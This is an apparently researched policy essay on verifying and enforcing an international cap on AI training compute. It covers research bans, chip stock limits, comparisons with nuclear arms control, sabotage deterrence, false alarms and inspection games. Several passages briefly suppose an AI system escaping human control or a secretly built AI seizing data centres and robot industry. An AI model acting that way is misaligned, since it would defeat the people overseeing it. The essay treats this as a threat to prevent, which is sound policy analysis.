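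A ban on the research itself would address the cause, but governments would have to verify it. Scher describes 28 mechanisms that might help. Eight are for finding covert projects, 12 for watching declared organisations, five for checking how declared chips are used, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Some are familiar from other industries. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. American nuclear plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978. Newer ideas include AI systems that read a company's code and report only suspected violations, and a rule limiting code to 5% of a model's training data so that the model doesn't become good at AI research.

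The main obstacle to enforcing the ban is that useful experiments can be small. Scher cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for around half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a covert programme would still need more chips to learn which of its discoveries worked at scale. Governments would also have relatively few people to monitor, since probably only tens of thousands can do frontier research.

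That second advantage disappears once AI systems can do the research, because a covert programme then needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure whether governments could verify a ban. Enforcement would therefore be much easier if governments reached an agreement before such systems exist, because they would mainly have to monitor people. After that, they would have to find every copy and every chip that could run one.

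Scher also acknowledges a moral and political objection, that controls on research could help governments suppress dissent or legitimate science. Scher and colleagues call such controls "normally a bad idea" but defend them as necessary because better methods would otherwise undo the limit on compute.

### Fewer chips

If the world had fewer chips, every violation would take longer, whatever methods the violator used. MIRI's treaty allows its governing council to limit chip production so that countries can replace old chips and expand modestly but cannot stockpile chips for open breakout. Scher and colleagues also consider having governments dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues reject this stricter option because it would end much of the safe use of existing models.

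Reducing the declared stock also would not shrink the hidden one, and the cuts would have to be steep to keep pace with better methods. In the earlier example, a state that could quickly switch 95,000 H100s to prohibited training would give the other parties a month's warning. If methods improved by a factor of 3 a year, the parties would have to cut that number to about 32,000 after one year and 11,000 after two to preserve the month. Still, if governments could not verify a research ban, reducing the declared stock would be the only one of these measures that lengthened the time an open breakout takes.

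### Can a cap do more than buy time?

Some people conclude that a cap can only postpone danger. If the danger level starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls threefold a year, after ten years it is about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, an amount of computation that a single H100 can perform in seven weeks. No margin that still allows useful AI could cover a drop that large, and the halt MIRI wants could last for decades.

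One reply is that a limited period may be enough. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially, although they would not count on it. Governments could use the time to study how to control AI systems and to develop better verification. But a five-year pause requires a margin of about 240 if algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, 100,000 if they improve by a factor of 10, and a million if they improve by a factor of 16. Only the first is close to what a cap of 10^24 FLOP might provide.

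Supporters of a longer halt reply that the trend comes from human effort, which an agreement can reduce. For a hundredfold margin to last 20 years, the danger level can fall by no more than about a fifth each year. The figure of 1.09 a year for progress that does not depend on scale is well within that limit, but every rate in the table above far exceeds it. A halt lasting decades therefore depends on a research ban that works for just as long. One secret discovery as large as the transformer would use up almost nine of the 20 years.

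## Whether a high or a low limit is more stable

The calculations so far have compared a violator's hidden chips with the danger level. Nuclear strategists faced a similar problem around 1960, since inspectors couldn't guarantee that they would find every hidden missile. But the strategists compared hidden missiles with the number each side could openly keep. Ten hidden missiles would double a permitted force of 10 but add only 1% to a permitted force of 1,000. By this reasoning, a treaty that permits more weapons can be safer than one that permits fewer. Some designers of AI agreements have reached the same conclusion about chips, while others think it is a dangerous mistake.

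### Hidden missiles in a nuclear treaty

The economist Thomas Schelling gives an example in *The strategy of conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). Suppose a country can deter a surprise attack if it expects to have 100 missiles left to retaliate with, and each missile the attacker fires has an even chance of destroying its target. If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker can reduce them to about 100 by firing one shot at each. If the defender has 400, this takes two shots at each, and if it has 800, three.

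| Missiles permitted to each side | Missiles the attacker must fire | Missiles it must have hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | just over 200 | a few |
| 400 | just over 800 | just over 400 |
| 800 | just over 2,400 | just over 1,600 |

The last column is calculated by subtraction and assumes that the attacker fires all its missiles. At a limit of 200, a few hidden missiles could make an attack worth trying, while at a limit of 800 the attacker would have to hide twice as many missiles as the limit allows.

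The permitted missiles give this protection because their owner can use them to retaliate. In an essay from the same period, Schelling (1960) wrote that thinking about arms control had recently begun to treat the ability to retaliate as something to make more secure rather than reduce. He developed these ideas with Morton Halperin in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), and a chapter of *Arms and Influence* covers "the dynamics of mutual alarm", in which each side's fear of an attack gives it a reason to attack first. A treaty with very low limits can increase that alarm because each side knows that a small secret force would be enough.

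Jerome Wiesner, an engineer on the President's Science Advisory Committee, applied the same reasoning to inspection in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. He argued that an agreement allowing each side a large missile force needs less assurance against a small hidden force than an agreement banning missiles. Later writers drew this relation as the Wiesner curve, which shows the amount of inspection required rising with the degree of disarmament.

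Wiesner worried mainly about the stock of bombs that already existed. He reported that inspectors who relied on physical evidence alone might misjudge a country's past production by 50 to 500 large nuclear weapons. That error is tolerable if both sides keep thousands of weapons, but it could give one side a monopoly if both are supposed to have none. He therefore wanted countries to keep a small deterrent force until they had considerable confidence in the inspections.

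Wiesner also pointed out that inspectors need only a good chance of finding one hidden missile if there are many, because one is enough to prove bad faith. This favours high limits, under which a violator would have to hide hundreds of missiles, giving inspectors hundreds of chances to find one. But he did not think high limits would always be best. His goal was total disarmament under an international security system, and he expected inspection to become easier along the way, as countries had fewer military secrets to protect.

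Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay on the origins of the American-Soviet arms talks, says the permitted total should be large enough that only a violation "too large to be hidden" could overwhelm it, but small enough to end the build-up. The Nixon administration spent part of 1969 and 1970 studying what that level should be. American officials later judged treaties by a related standard called effective verification. Inspectors could miss small violations, but they had to catch any militarily significant one early enough for the United States to respond and deny the violator the benefit.

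That standard leaves room for politics, because somebody has to decide which violations are significant. A chapter published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, mentions the suspicion that officials who called a proposed ban unverifiable just opposed it, although the chapter finds real difficulties in most proposals. For a compute agreement, "early enough" means within the response window, which a negotiator can estimate from the danger level and the number of hidden chips. Whether a given number of hidden chips is significant depends on what the other parties fear a violator would do with them.

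### Plan A and the case for many chips

In Plan A, the agreement in the AI Futures Project's AI 2040 scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Companies continue to train and sell AI there. According to Astral Codex Ten, the limit caps what the systems can do, and both governments raise it at the same time and by the same amount. They raise it quickly in the early 2030s and stop in the mid-2030s, when the systems are about as capable as the most gifted people. Those systems then work on making more capable systems safe.

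The scenario assumes a declared stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 and a covert programme that might have 500,000, equal to 0.25% of the declared stock. If the parties had cut the declared stock to 1 million, the same hidden chips would equal 50% of it.

AI Futures Project expects an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly produce stronger systems. Its *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* estimates that this would go about six times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. About half of the declared stock in the scenario works on AI research, so legal research has 200 times as many chips as the covert programme. If the same relationship holds across that gap, the covert programme would advance about 60 times more slowly than a single project with all the legal research chips,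 or between 18 and 120 times across the interval. If the declared stock were 1 million chips, divided in the same way, the covert programme would have as many research chips as everyone else combined.

This extrapolation is rough, and it makes the high limit look better than it is in two ways. The legal chips are split among many competing companies, and the agreement requires those companies to hold back while the covert programme can go as fast as it is able. The law-abiding parties can use their large declared stock to stay ahead only if the ceiling allows it.

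The project also wants legal progress to come from more chips instead of better methods, because a covert programme can copy a leaked method but not a chip. Raising the ceiling by adding hardware therefore keeps the extra capability with the owners of the declared chips.

The other argument for a permissive agreement is that it may last longer. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, thinks the greatest risk of going too slowly is that the agreement will collapse. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the last of them expired in 2026, and by his count the Iran deal lasted barely two years. Under Plan A, the parties would get new medicines, very fast economic growth and an income for every citizen while the agreement was in force, so they would have more to lose by leaving it. Plan A is sympathetic to a complete halt but expects one to be unstable and hard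 to sell, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of responses, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

### The case for few chips

The chips that produce Plan A's economic benefits would also make its failure dangerous. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares accumulating them to stopping a fire at a city's gates and then filling the streets with dry wood. In the scenario, the number of chips grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while the agreement holds back the software that could use them for an intelligence explosion. If the agreement failed, that software would have far more hardware to run on than if there had never been an agreement.

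Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion about five times faster. The table uses his figure, and both ends of the project's interval, for an explosion that would have taken a year with 2030 chips.

| Agreement fails in | Growth in chips since 2030 | 3.5 times faster per tenfold | 5 times faster | 8 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 30 days | 15 days | 6 days |
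| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 2.4 days | 14 hours | 2 hours |

The shortest times are doubtful because they come from extending one estimate across four orders of magnitude, and adding chips eventually stops saving time. But even in the slowest column, governments have only a month in 2033 and less than three days in 2040.

Banned software methods would accumulate too. Plan A requires companies to publish their new methods, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A government that left the agreement could apply all the banned methods at once. More countries and companies would also own enough chips to try this. Each of them might fear that another was about to start and be tempted to go first. Schelling described the same kind of mutual alarm between countries armed with missiles.

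How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without an agreement. As Davidson notes, someone who thinks an ordinary intelligence explosion has a 99% chance of killing everyone loses little by making a failed agreement more dangerous. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, and thinks a shortage of chips would otherwise prevent an explosion, could lose a great deal.

His alternative is to stop adding chips and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. He concedes that this has serious drawbacks. With more hardware, developers can use large models that reason in ordinary language, whereas getting more from the same hardware may require models whose reasoning people can't read. Better software also leaks to covert programmes. To counter this, he suggests stronger security, methods that work only at large scale, and software matched so closely to the legal projects' chips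 that it runs poorly on anything else. The AI Futures Project accepts that a version of Plan A that worked mainly by limiting compute is worth studying, and says it would be easier to enforce than its own version.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to go much further and dismantle the supply chain, much as in the option that Scher and colleagues rejected. The United States, its allies and China would destroy many chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. They would also disperse the engineers so that their shared knowledge was lost. The commenter estimated that if the agreement then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again, and could use that time to negotiate a new agreement. The commenter also doubted that regulators could slow the spread of better methods by more than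 a factor of two, and had more confidence in governments' ability to control physical objects.

Defenders of the scenario replied by applying Wiesner's argument to AI chips. A covert programme with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but it might gain a lot in a world that had destroyed its chips. If the programme improved its methods by a factor of 10 or 100 while negotiations dragged on, it could be within a few years of automating AI research, and nobody else would have the hardware to catch up.

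The commenter answered that such a programme would probably fail for other reasons. Spies would have a better than 70% chance of finding it, its chips would mostly wear out after about five years without replacements, and an AI without existing factories and robots would have to build them where everyone else could see. Under Plan A, a secretly built AI could try to take over the large legal data centres and robot industry. The estimates on both sides are informal, but the point about factories is a good one, because a large legal economy can help a violator as well as outweigh one.

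These proposals differ in how capable legal AI may become and in how many chips the parties keep. Using the word "limit" for both can conflate them.

| Design | Legal AI | Declared stock |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | no new model above 10^24 FLOP | existing chips stay, with modest growth at most |
| Plan A | a ceiling that both governments raise | grows about 10,000-fold by 2040 |
| Davidson's alternative | rises slowly through better software | stops growing |
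| Dismantling | no new advanced models | mostly destroyed |

Under MIRI's combination of a low cap and many remaining chips, the declared chips may not be used to train anything advanced, so they do little to offset a covert programme while the agreement lasts. A violator with 10,000 H100-equivalents would use more compute within days than any new legal model, although matching the largest existing models would take longer. In an open breakout, the declared chips would quickly become dangerous.

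### A rival's advantage or a danger to everyone

MIRI accepts this weakness because it is mainly worried that whoever builds a sufficiently capable system will lose control of it. A government that mainly fears a rival gaining a decisive lead should look at the ratio of hidden to declared chips, since its own chips could help it keep up. A government that shares MIRI's worry should look at the number of hidden chips. At 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100-equivalents perform 10^27 FLOP in about 58 days, whether the rest of the world has another million or another 200 million. If a system trained with that much compute would escape human control, a larger declared stock would not stop anyone from building it.

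Part of the dispute is therefore about the danger level. If it is 10^29 FLOP, the same hidden chips would need about 16 years to reach it, and the covert programme would be a threat mainly if its owner could gain an advantage with weaker AI. The AI Futures Project expects a covert programme to need more than a decade, so it has reason to care about the ratio. MIRI thinks nobody knows the danger level and is unwilling to rely on it being high.

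The parties' fears also affect whether they would cheat. The commenter who proposed dismantling the industry expected that governments alarmed enough to destroy their own chip factories would be too afraid of AI to build it in secret. Another commenter on the same AI Futures Project post disagreed, arguing that such governments would agree on a lower ceiling and that each would still gain an advantage by secretly exceeding it somewhat. The first commenter treats any stronger AI as a danger to its owner. If there is a range in which stronger AI is useful to its owner and bad for everyone else, as the second commenter assumes, frightened governments still have a motive to cheat.

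Permitted chips could give some protection against an uncontrollable system if the parties used them for defence. The AI Futures Project imagines spending up to $100 trillion on defences against biological attacks, cyberattacks and manipulation by AI, but lists how to spend it as an open problem. Such defences would give the declared stock a purpose even for people who worry about absolute danger. Nobody knows whether they would work against a system more capable than the ones that built them. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in Mowshowitz's survey, doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people working with AI to make AI safe would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the plan is most likely to succeed by producing evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down.

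The ratio between countries' declared stocks also matters. In Davidson's account, the United States owns 35% of active compute in 2040 under Plan A and China owns 20%. Stored chips are divided in proportion to countries' holdings before the agreement, with 80% belonging to the United States and 8% to China. Destroying the active data centres would return the ratio to about ten to one, but if the agreement failed and those data centres were left intact, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today. An American government concerned mainly with relative advantage could therefore reject Plan A even if inspectors had found every hidden chip.

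### Where the comparison with missiles fails

In Schelling's argument, the missiles an agreement permits keep their owner safe because the owner can fire them after an attack. A declared data centre has no comparable use. Its owner could respond to a covert programme by starting a prohibited training run, but that would end the agreement. If the danger is an uncontrollable system, the second run would also add to that danger.

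Plan A tries to supply the missing deterrent by placing each side's data centres where the other can destroy them. Davidson observes in Forethought's critique that this reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Fear of retaliation stops a country from firing its nuclear weapons, as intended. Under Plan A, the same fear could stop a country from destroying a violator's data centres, because it would expect to lose its own, yet the agreement works only if the country destroys them anyway.

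Wiesner took some comfort in the fact that a new weapon is not a serious threat until a country has tested it and produced it in quantity. But a trained AI needs no production line, because its owner can copy it onto every suitable chip within hours. The number of chips still limits how many copies can run at once, so a covert programme with 0.25% as many chips as the legal projects could run about 0.25% as many copies of the same model. This ratio still matters for work that depends on the number of copies, such as running an economy. It matters much less if a few copies of a better model can do what a million copies of a weaker one cannot.

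Because software is easy to copy, a high limit also gives thieves more to steal. Under a low limit, they would find little beyond the models that already exist. A covert programme that steals the parameters of the best legal model immediately catches up with the legal frontier, and can then train the model further with banned methods. Plan A would give data centres connections so slow that sending out a model's parameters would take decades, and would search people who enter or leave. In the scenario, the consortium becomes confident enough in its security to resume development in January 2030. The AI Futures Project says that the parties could stay paused for longer if they were not confident, but the plan depends on their eventually agreeing whether theft is preventable. The AI Futures Project also wants better ways to limit distillation, which requires no theft.

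Unlike a hidden missile, an AI system can help to build a better one, so a small initial lead in AI may grow. Plan A's figures show how this could reduce a favourable ratio. According to Forethought, the stock of chips grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year until 2040. Suppose a covert programme has a fixed number of chips but improves its methods threefold a year, while legal projects are barred from using the new methods. The programme would fall behind until 2033 and then gain on the legal projects by a factor of 1.5 to 2.4 a year. A programme with few chips would probably make discoveries more slowly than this, but it could also read about the banned methods in the legal projects' publications.

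These differences weaken the case for a high limit but don't remove it, so negotiators would have to choose while still unsure which danger was greater. Davidson argues that they should start with few chips, because it is easier to add chips later than to persuade people to destroy valuable ones. Wiesner recommended the opposite order for nuclear weapons, with each side keeping a small deterrent force at first and giving it up only once inspectors had earned trust. Wiesner's approach is better if hidden chips are the main threat, since inspectors will know least about them in the first years, while Davidson's is better if the main threat is what the declared chips could do after a collapse. A freeze at the existing stock would neither increase the hidden share, as dismantling would, nor add to the chips a government could turn to prohibited training.

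## Responding to a detected violation

The prospect of detection deters a state only if it expects the other parties to respond. Fred Iklé, a political scientist who later headed the American arms control agency, made this argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection – What?", when governments were debating how to detect secret nuclear tests. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reports his warning that a state might cheat even if it expected to be caught, provided it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

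An earlier memorandum, Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), considers four consequences for a violator: world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and military measures that go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget. He thought sanctions would worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might be unwilling to keep them up if they endangered its other policies. Military measures that only restore the situation are also a weak deterrent, because a violator who is caught ends up no worse off than if there had been no agreement, while one who escapes detection gains.

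He therefore wanted the injured parties to threaten more than restoration. They would have to show in advance that they were willing to spend more on defence and to risk a faster arms race.

### What each response takes

Parties to a compute cap could respond to a violation by demanding an inspection, imposing sanctions, resuming their own training, or sabotaging or attacking the violator's project. There is little evidence on how long these responses take, and most of it comes from nuclear cases.

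| Response | Time needed | Effect on the prohibited run |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection demand | days if the host cooperates; possibly years if it refuses, as in Syria | none until inspectors confirm the violation |
| New sanctions | probably more than a year to work, by Chin and Lincy's judgement on Iran | raises its cost |
| Resuming one's own programme | the length of a matching run, plus any time needed to convert chips | offsets it, if the danger is a rival's lead |
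| Sabotage | no reliable public figure; depends on access gained beforehand | delays or corrupts it |
| Military strike | hours or days once ordered; the decision may take months | destroys chips at known sites |

A state can respond to a violation by resuming its own programme, which can be quick. Suppose a violator has been training on 10,000 H100-equivalents for 180 days when the other parties discover it. A state that can immediately use 100,000 H100-equivalents for a single run catches up in 20 days. But if its chips first need three months of rewiring, it reaches 10^26 FLOP on about day 299, ten days after the violator does. Controls that slow an open breakout therefore also slow this response.

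Governments may take longer to decide on a response than to carry it out. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement, and that it keeps observing the terms long after an opponent has broken them. Roberts is less pessimistic, pointing out that arms control has gained standing bodies for handling violations since 1961, and that an American negotiator credited sanctions with helping to change North Korea's course in the 1990s.

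Other countries may also see no reason to join a response. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's, because neither group felt directly threatened. A covert AI project that might escape human control would threaten every country, which should make a coalition easier to build, but only among governments that believe the danger is real. Many governments may stay out if they see the project as one power's attempt to overtake another.

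Governments could save time by agreeing on responses before a violation occurs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States commit to specific measures, such as economic sanctions, in response to theft of its AI models or attacks on its AI infrastructure. It suggests a detailed, mostly secret internal plan and a shorter, deliberately less specific public statement. Parties to a compute cap could prepare for violations in the same way. But an American threat to punish attacks on its data centres would also discourage other countries from sabotaging them if the United States violated the cap.

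### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists expect countries to sabotage one another's AI projects even without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable its project before it succeeds.

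Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even overcoming their nuclear deterrents, and that the rivals could not trust a promise of restraint. The rivals would also have the means to intervene, because frontier training needs large data centres that are hard to put underground, AI companies have lax security, and the chip supply chain is fragile.

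The name recalls mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, but MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance rather than on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Stopping a project this way could work even if the target never learned who was responsible.

The possible actions form an escalation ladder. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, places cyberattacks and covert damage to cables or power connections at the bottom, assassinations of researchers and missile strikes on data centres further up, and nuclear attacks at the top. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss in advance which AI activities would provoke which actions, so that a minor act of sabotage serves as a warning and doesn't start a war.

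Hendrycks and Khoja also respond to an objection from researchers at RAND, an American research institute, that the threat of sabotage may deter nobody. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well try. This resembles Iklé's doubt about merely restorative measures. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend resources on protecting its project, and that ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions and justify stronger action. This gives states a reason to heed the threat, but much of the deterrent effect then comes from the possibility of escalation beyond the AI project.

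Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, using China and the United States as the example. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then attack the American project, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25%. These estimates are his rough judgements about a world without a compute agreement, but they show that an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is fairly likely.

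#### Whether rivals would notice in time

MAIM works only if rivals recognise the bid before it succeeds. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that they would. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may leave no sign visible to satellites. He cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials in January 2025 even though the United States had watched Chinese AI for years. He also expects development to be spread across many laboratories and sites, which would stretch intelligence services further.

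Responding to a violation is harder when AI development moves quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating fully autonomous AI research as the red line, the activity that would provoke sabotage. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis uses a framework in which deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. He objects that autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond after a state had crossed the line.

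Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this period at months to years. If it is shorter, they say, transparency measures could support earlier red lines with "wider safety margins". They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that a threat can deter even if nobody knows exactly what would trigger it. This last point holds for actions that rivals can see, but a state that expects to keep its project secret has much less reason to fear an ambiguous threat.

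A compute cap would be a more precise red line than "autonomous research". It would also address Delaney's concern that a state could enlarge its training runs in steps, each too small to seem serious enough to justify sabotage. But governments would still find it hard to justify a missile strike over a run that had only just crossed a cap of 10^24 FLOP. A low cap gives them time to begin with milder responses, if they know about the run.

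MAIM may also become less effective over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better algorithms, better hardware and distributed training could eventually make large data centres unnecessary, leaving saboteurs with fewer obvious targets. Rivals might still threaten the known industry of a state with a hidden project, but an attack on that industry would punish the state without stopping the project.

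### How much delay strikes would buy

A 2026 model estimates how long attacks on chips and chip factories would delay the United States and China in reaching advanced AI milestones, including superintelligence. The milestones are defined by the AI Futures Project, and the model assigns each a level of effective FLOP, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra compute. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, the same chips produce twice as many effective FLOP.

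The model projects each country's compute from a forecast of global growth and data on existing clusters. China's share of the world's compute starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the attack, on the assumption that the United States has partly closed off imports, smuggling and remote access. In the model, destroying chips also slows algorithmic progress because it leaves researchers less compute for experiments.

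| Attack | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Largest data centres only, 50–90% of existing compute | little delay, because new chips soon replace the losses |
| Chip factories only | nearly ten times the peak delay, but useful mainly if the attack comes early |
| Both together | a similar peak delay, which remains available until later |
| Both, then 90% of new compute every month | the longest delay |

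The model suggests a delay of roughly one to five years. For attacks in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario. Achieving even these delays would require striking several dozen sites in a nuclear power's territory, and the model's author considers such an attack by China on the United States almost infeasible.

The victim can also recover some of the loss by reorganising. In the model, the government gives 90% of the surviving compute to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This nearly offsets the effect of the combined attack on data centres and factories. If the attacker hits only the factories, the leading company could end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

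These results depend on the victim continuing to build data centres at the planned pace, but investors and insurers might withdraw after an attack. The model also treats algorithmic gains as equally useful at every scale. The experiments comparing transformers with older designs suggest that the benefits of some methods depend on scale. If so, losing chips would set a country back further than the model estimates. The model omits attacks on power supplies and researchers, and cyberattacks that don't damage hardware.

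If an agreement limited chip production and inspectors tracked new chips, a violator could not easily replace its losses, so destroying a covert site with 10,000 H100-equivalents might stop the project for a long time. But the attacker would need to know where the site was. A strike also wouldn't erase the training already done if the violator had stored a copy of the model elsewhere. After 180 days of a 289-day run, that copy would contain 62% of the work, and the violator could finish in another 109 days if it found a similar number of chips.

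Attacks on chip factories gain the most time when they come early, before anyone has built a clearly dangerous system. But that is also when governments would have the weakest evidence that an attack was necessary and would run the greatest risk of starting a war over a mistake.

### False alarms and crisis stability

Strategists call a situation crisis-stable if no side has a strong reason to act before it is sure of the facts. In a passage on nuclear missiles that the blog Isegoria reproduces, Schelling wrote that a force that can respond within 15 minutes may deter an attack, but presents "an awful choice" when a warning is uncertain. Missiles that can survive an attack give their owner time to wait. Similarly, if a compute cap's safety margin gives a government months before a run becomes dangerous, the government could check an alarm before acting.

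The value of checking depends partly on how common violations are. Suppose inspectors have reason to examine 10,000 sites, and 5% of them are violating the cap. Their test detects 90% of violations and gives a false alarm at 5% of innocent sites. They then run a second, independent test with the same error rates at every site where the first test raised an alarm.

| | Violating sites | Innocent sites | Chance that an alarm is real |
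|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 500 | 9,500 | |
| After one alarm | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| After two alarms | 405 | about 24 | 94% |

A government that attacked after one alarm would be slightly more likely to hit an innocent site than a guilty one. A second alarm raises the chance of a real violation to 94%, while a negative second test lowers it to 9%. If only 1% of the sites were in violation, the chance of a real violation would be 15% after one alarm and 77% after two.

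The improvement depends on the tests having different causes of error. Suppose the second test also gives a false alarm at half the innocent sites that triggered the first, perhaps because both measure the same unusual but legal workload. A second alarm would then raise the probability only from 49% to 63%. Requiring two alarms also increases the number of violators missed, from 50 to 95 in the table.

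The time needed for a second test is therefore part of the response delay, and the margin has to cover it. Suppose detection takes three months, the response takes two, and a second test adds a month. At a danger level of 10^26 FLOP, the extra month lowers the number of hidden H100-equivalents that the other parties can tolerate from about 19,000 to about 16,000. That is a modest reduction in return for much better evidence. But a violator with 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, before inspectors had finished the second test.

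A government without time for the second test has to decide when the probability of a real violation is only 49%. It will act if it thinks that missing a real violation would be even slightly worse than acting against an innocent state. If it expects superintelligence to bring domination or extinction, it may think so even when acting against an innocent state would probably lead to a conventional war. If the government had time for the second test and that test also raised an alarm, the evidence would seldom be this weak.

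Its rival may anticipate the decision. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side fears that the other suspects it of being close to superintelligence, so it expects an attack and considers attacking first. Pool (1961), in *On Escalation and Deterrence*, reports a similar concern that missiles useful for a first strike but too vulnerable to survive one tempted the other side to attack early. A large data centre could be both threatening and vulnerable in the same way if its owner could quickly switch it to a dangerous run.

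Milder responses make it less harmful to act on weak evidence. If the probability of a violation is 49%, it may be reasonable to ask a declared site to pause training for a week while inspectors check the records. The owner of an innocent site would lose a week's work, which the parties could agree to compensate. Destroying the site would be much harder to justify at that probability, and a mistake could damage trust in later evidence. Roberts notes that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after attacks on its embassies, then failed to persuade critics that the plant had been making weapons.

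### When the process gives the violator time

More checking is not always safer, because it also gives a violator time to act. When inspectors demand access to a site, they reveal what they suspect. Syria, for example, cleared the site of its bombed reactor before inspectors arrived. An AI programme could respond by moving its chips, copying the partly trained model to another site, or borrowing more chips to finish sooner.

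Suppose again that the other parties detect the violator with 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 180, when its run has 109 days left. If they spend 30 days on a second test, 60 on diplomacy and 30 on preparing a response, the run ends 11 days before they act. The violator might also disperse its chips among 20 smaller sites. If this increases the remaining training time by 30%, as supposed in an earlier example, the run needs another 142 days plus the time the move takes. The other parties gain at least a month, but may lose track of the chips.

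At declared sites, the parties could avoid some of this by agreeing in advance that an unexplained alarm pauses training until inspectors clear it. The violator then gains nothing by prolonging the dispute, as long as inspectors can confirm that the chips are idle. A government that expels the inspectors can restart the run, but the other parties can immediately begin a stronger response.

A pause cannot be enforced at a site that inspectors have not found. Governments that suspect such a site have reason to confirm their suspicions quietly before demanding access, using a second informant or electricity records, while preparing their responses. Secrecy avoids warning the violator to disperse, but it also prevents potential allies from examining the evidence. Iklé thought the public would support penalties only if it saw such evidence as authoritative and impartial, and Roberts found that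 many American allies no longer trusted Washington's claims about violations. A small group of governments could share the evidence earlier, but each additional government makes a leak more likely.

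## A model of agreements whose response time shrinks

The time available to confirm and answer a violation can shrink while an agreement is in force. If two rival countries stop developing more capable AI but keep buying chips, one that breaks the agreement later can advance faster than it could have at the start. Gan (2026) models this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock* and calculates when cooperation would stop being worthwhile for the two countries.

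### Inspection games

Gan builds on inspection games, a branch of game theory that grew out of arms control studies in the 1960s (Avenhaus and Zamir, *Inspection Games*, 1995). In these games, an inspector checks whether another party obeys a rule that it might gain from breaking. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that leads the other party to obey.

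Ordinary statistical testing, such as sampling light bulbs in a factory, can assume that the items do not react to the sampling plan. A state that wants to cheat chooses its method with the plan in mind, so Avenhaus and Canty's *Compliance Quantified* (1996) combines statistics with game theory. Its chapter *Inspector Leadership* examines inspectors who announce their strategy in advance.

An example with invented numbers shows why an announcement can help. Suppose a state gains 3 from an undetected violation, loses 6 if inspectors catch it, and gets 0 if it complies. If p is the chance of being caught, a violation is worth 3(1 − p) − 6p on average, which is negative once p exceeds one third. An inspector who commits to catching more than a third of violations therefore makes cheating worse for the state than complying. Without that commitment, an inspector who expected compliance would be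 tempted to save money by inspecting less, and the state could exploit this by cheating.

Gan adds a deadline. Catching the violator matters only if the other country still has time to respond.

### A pause in which chips keep accumulating

The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop research that would make AI more capable and continue research on safety, so the gap between them stays the same. Each country's stock of chips doubles every six months. Doubling the speed of research takes four times as many chips, so research capacity doubles once a year.

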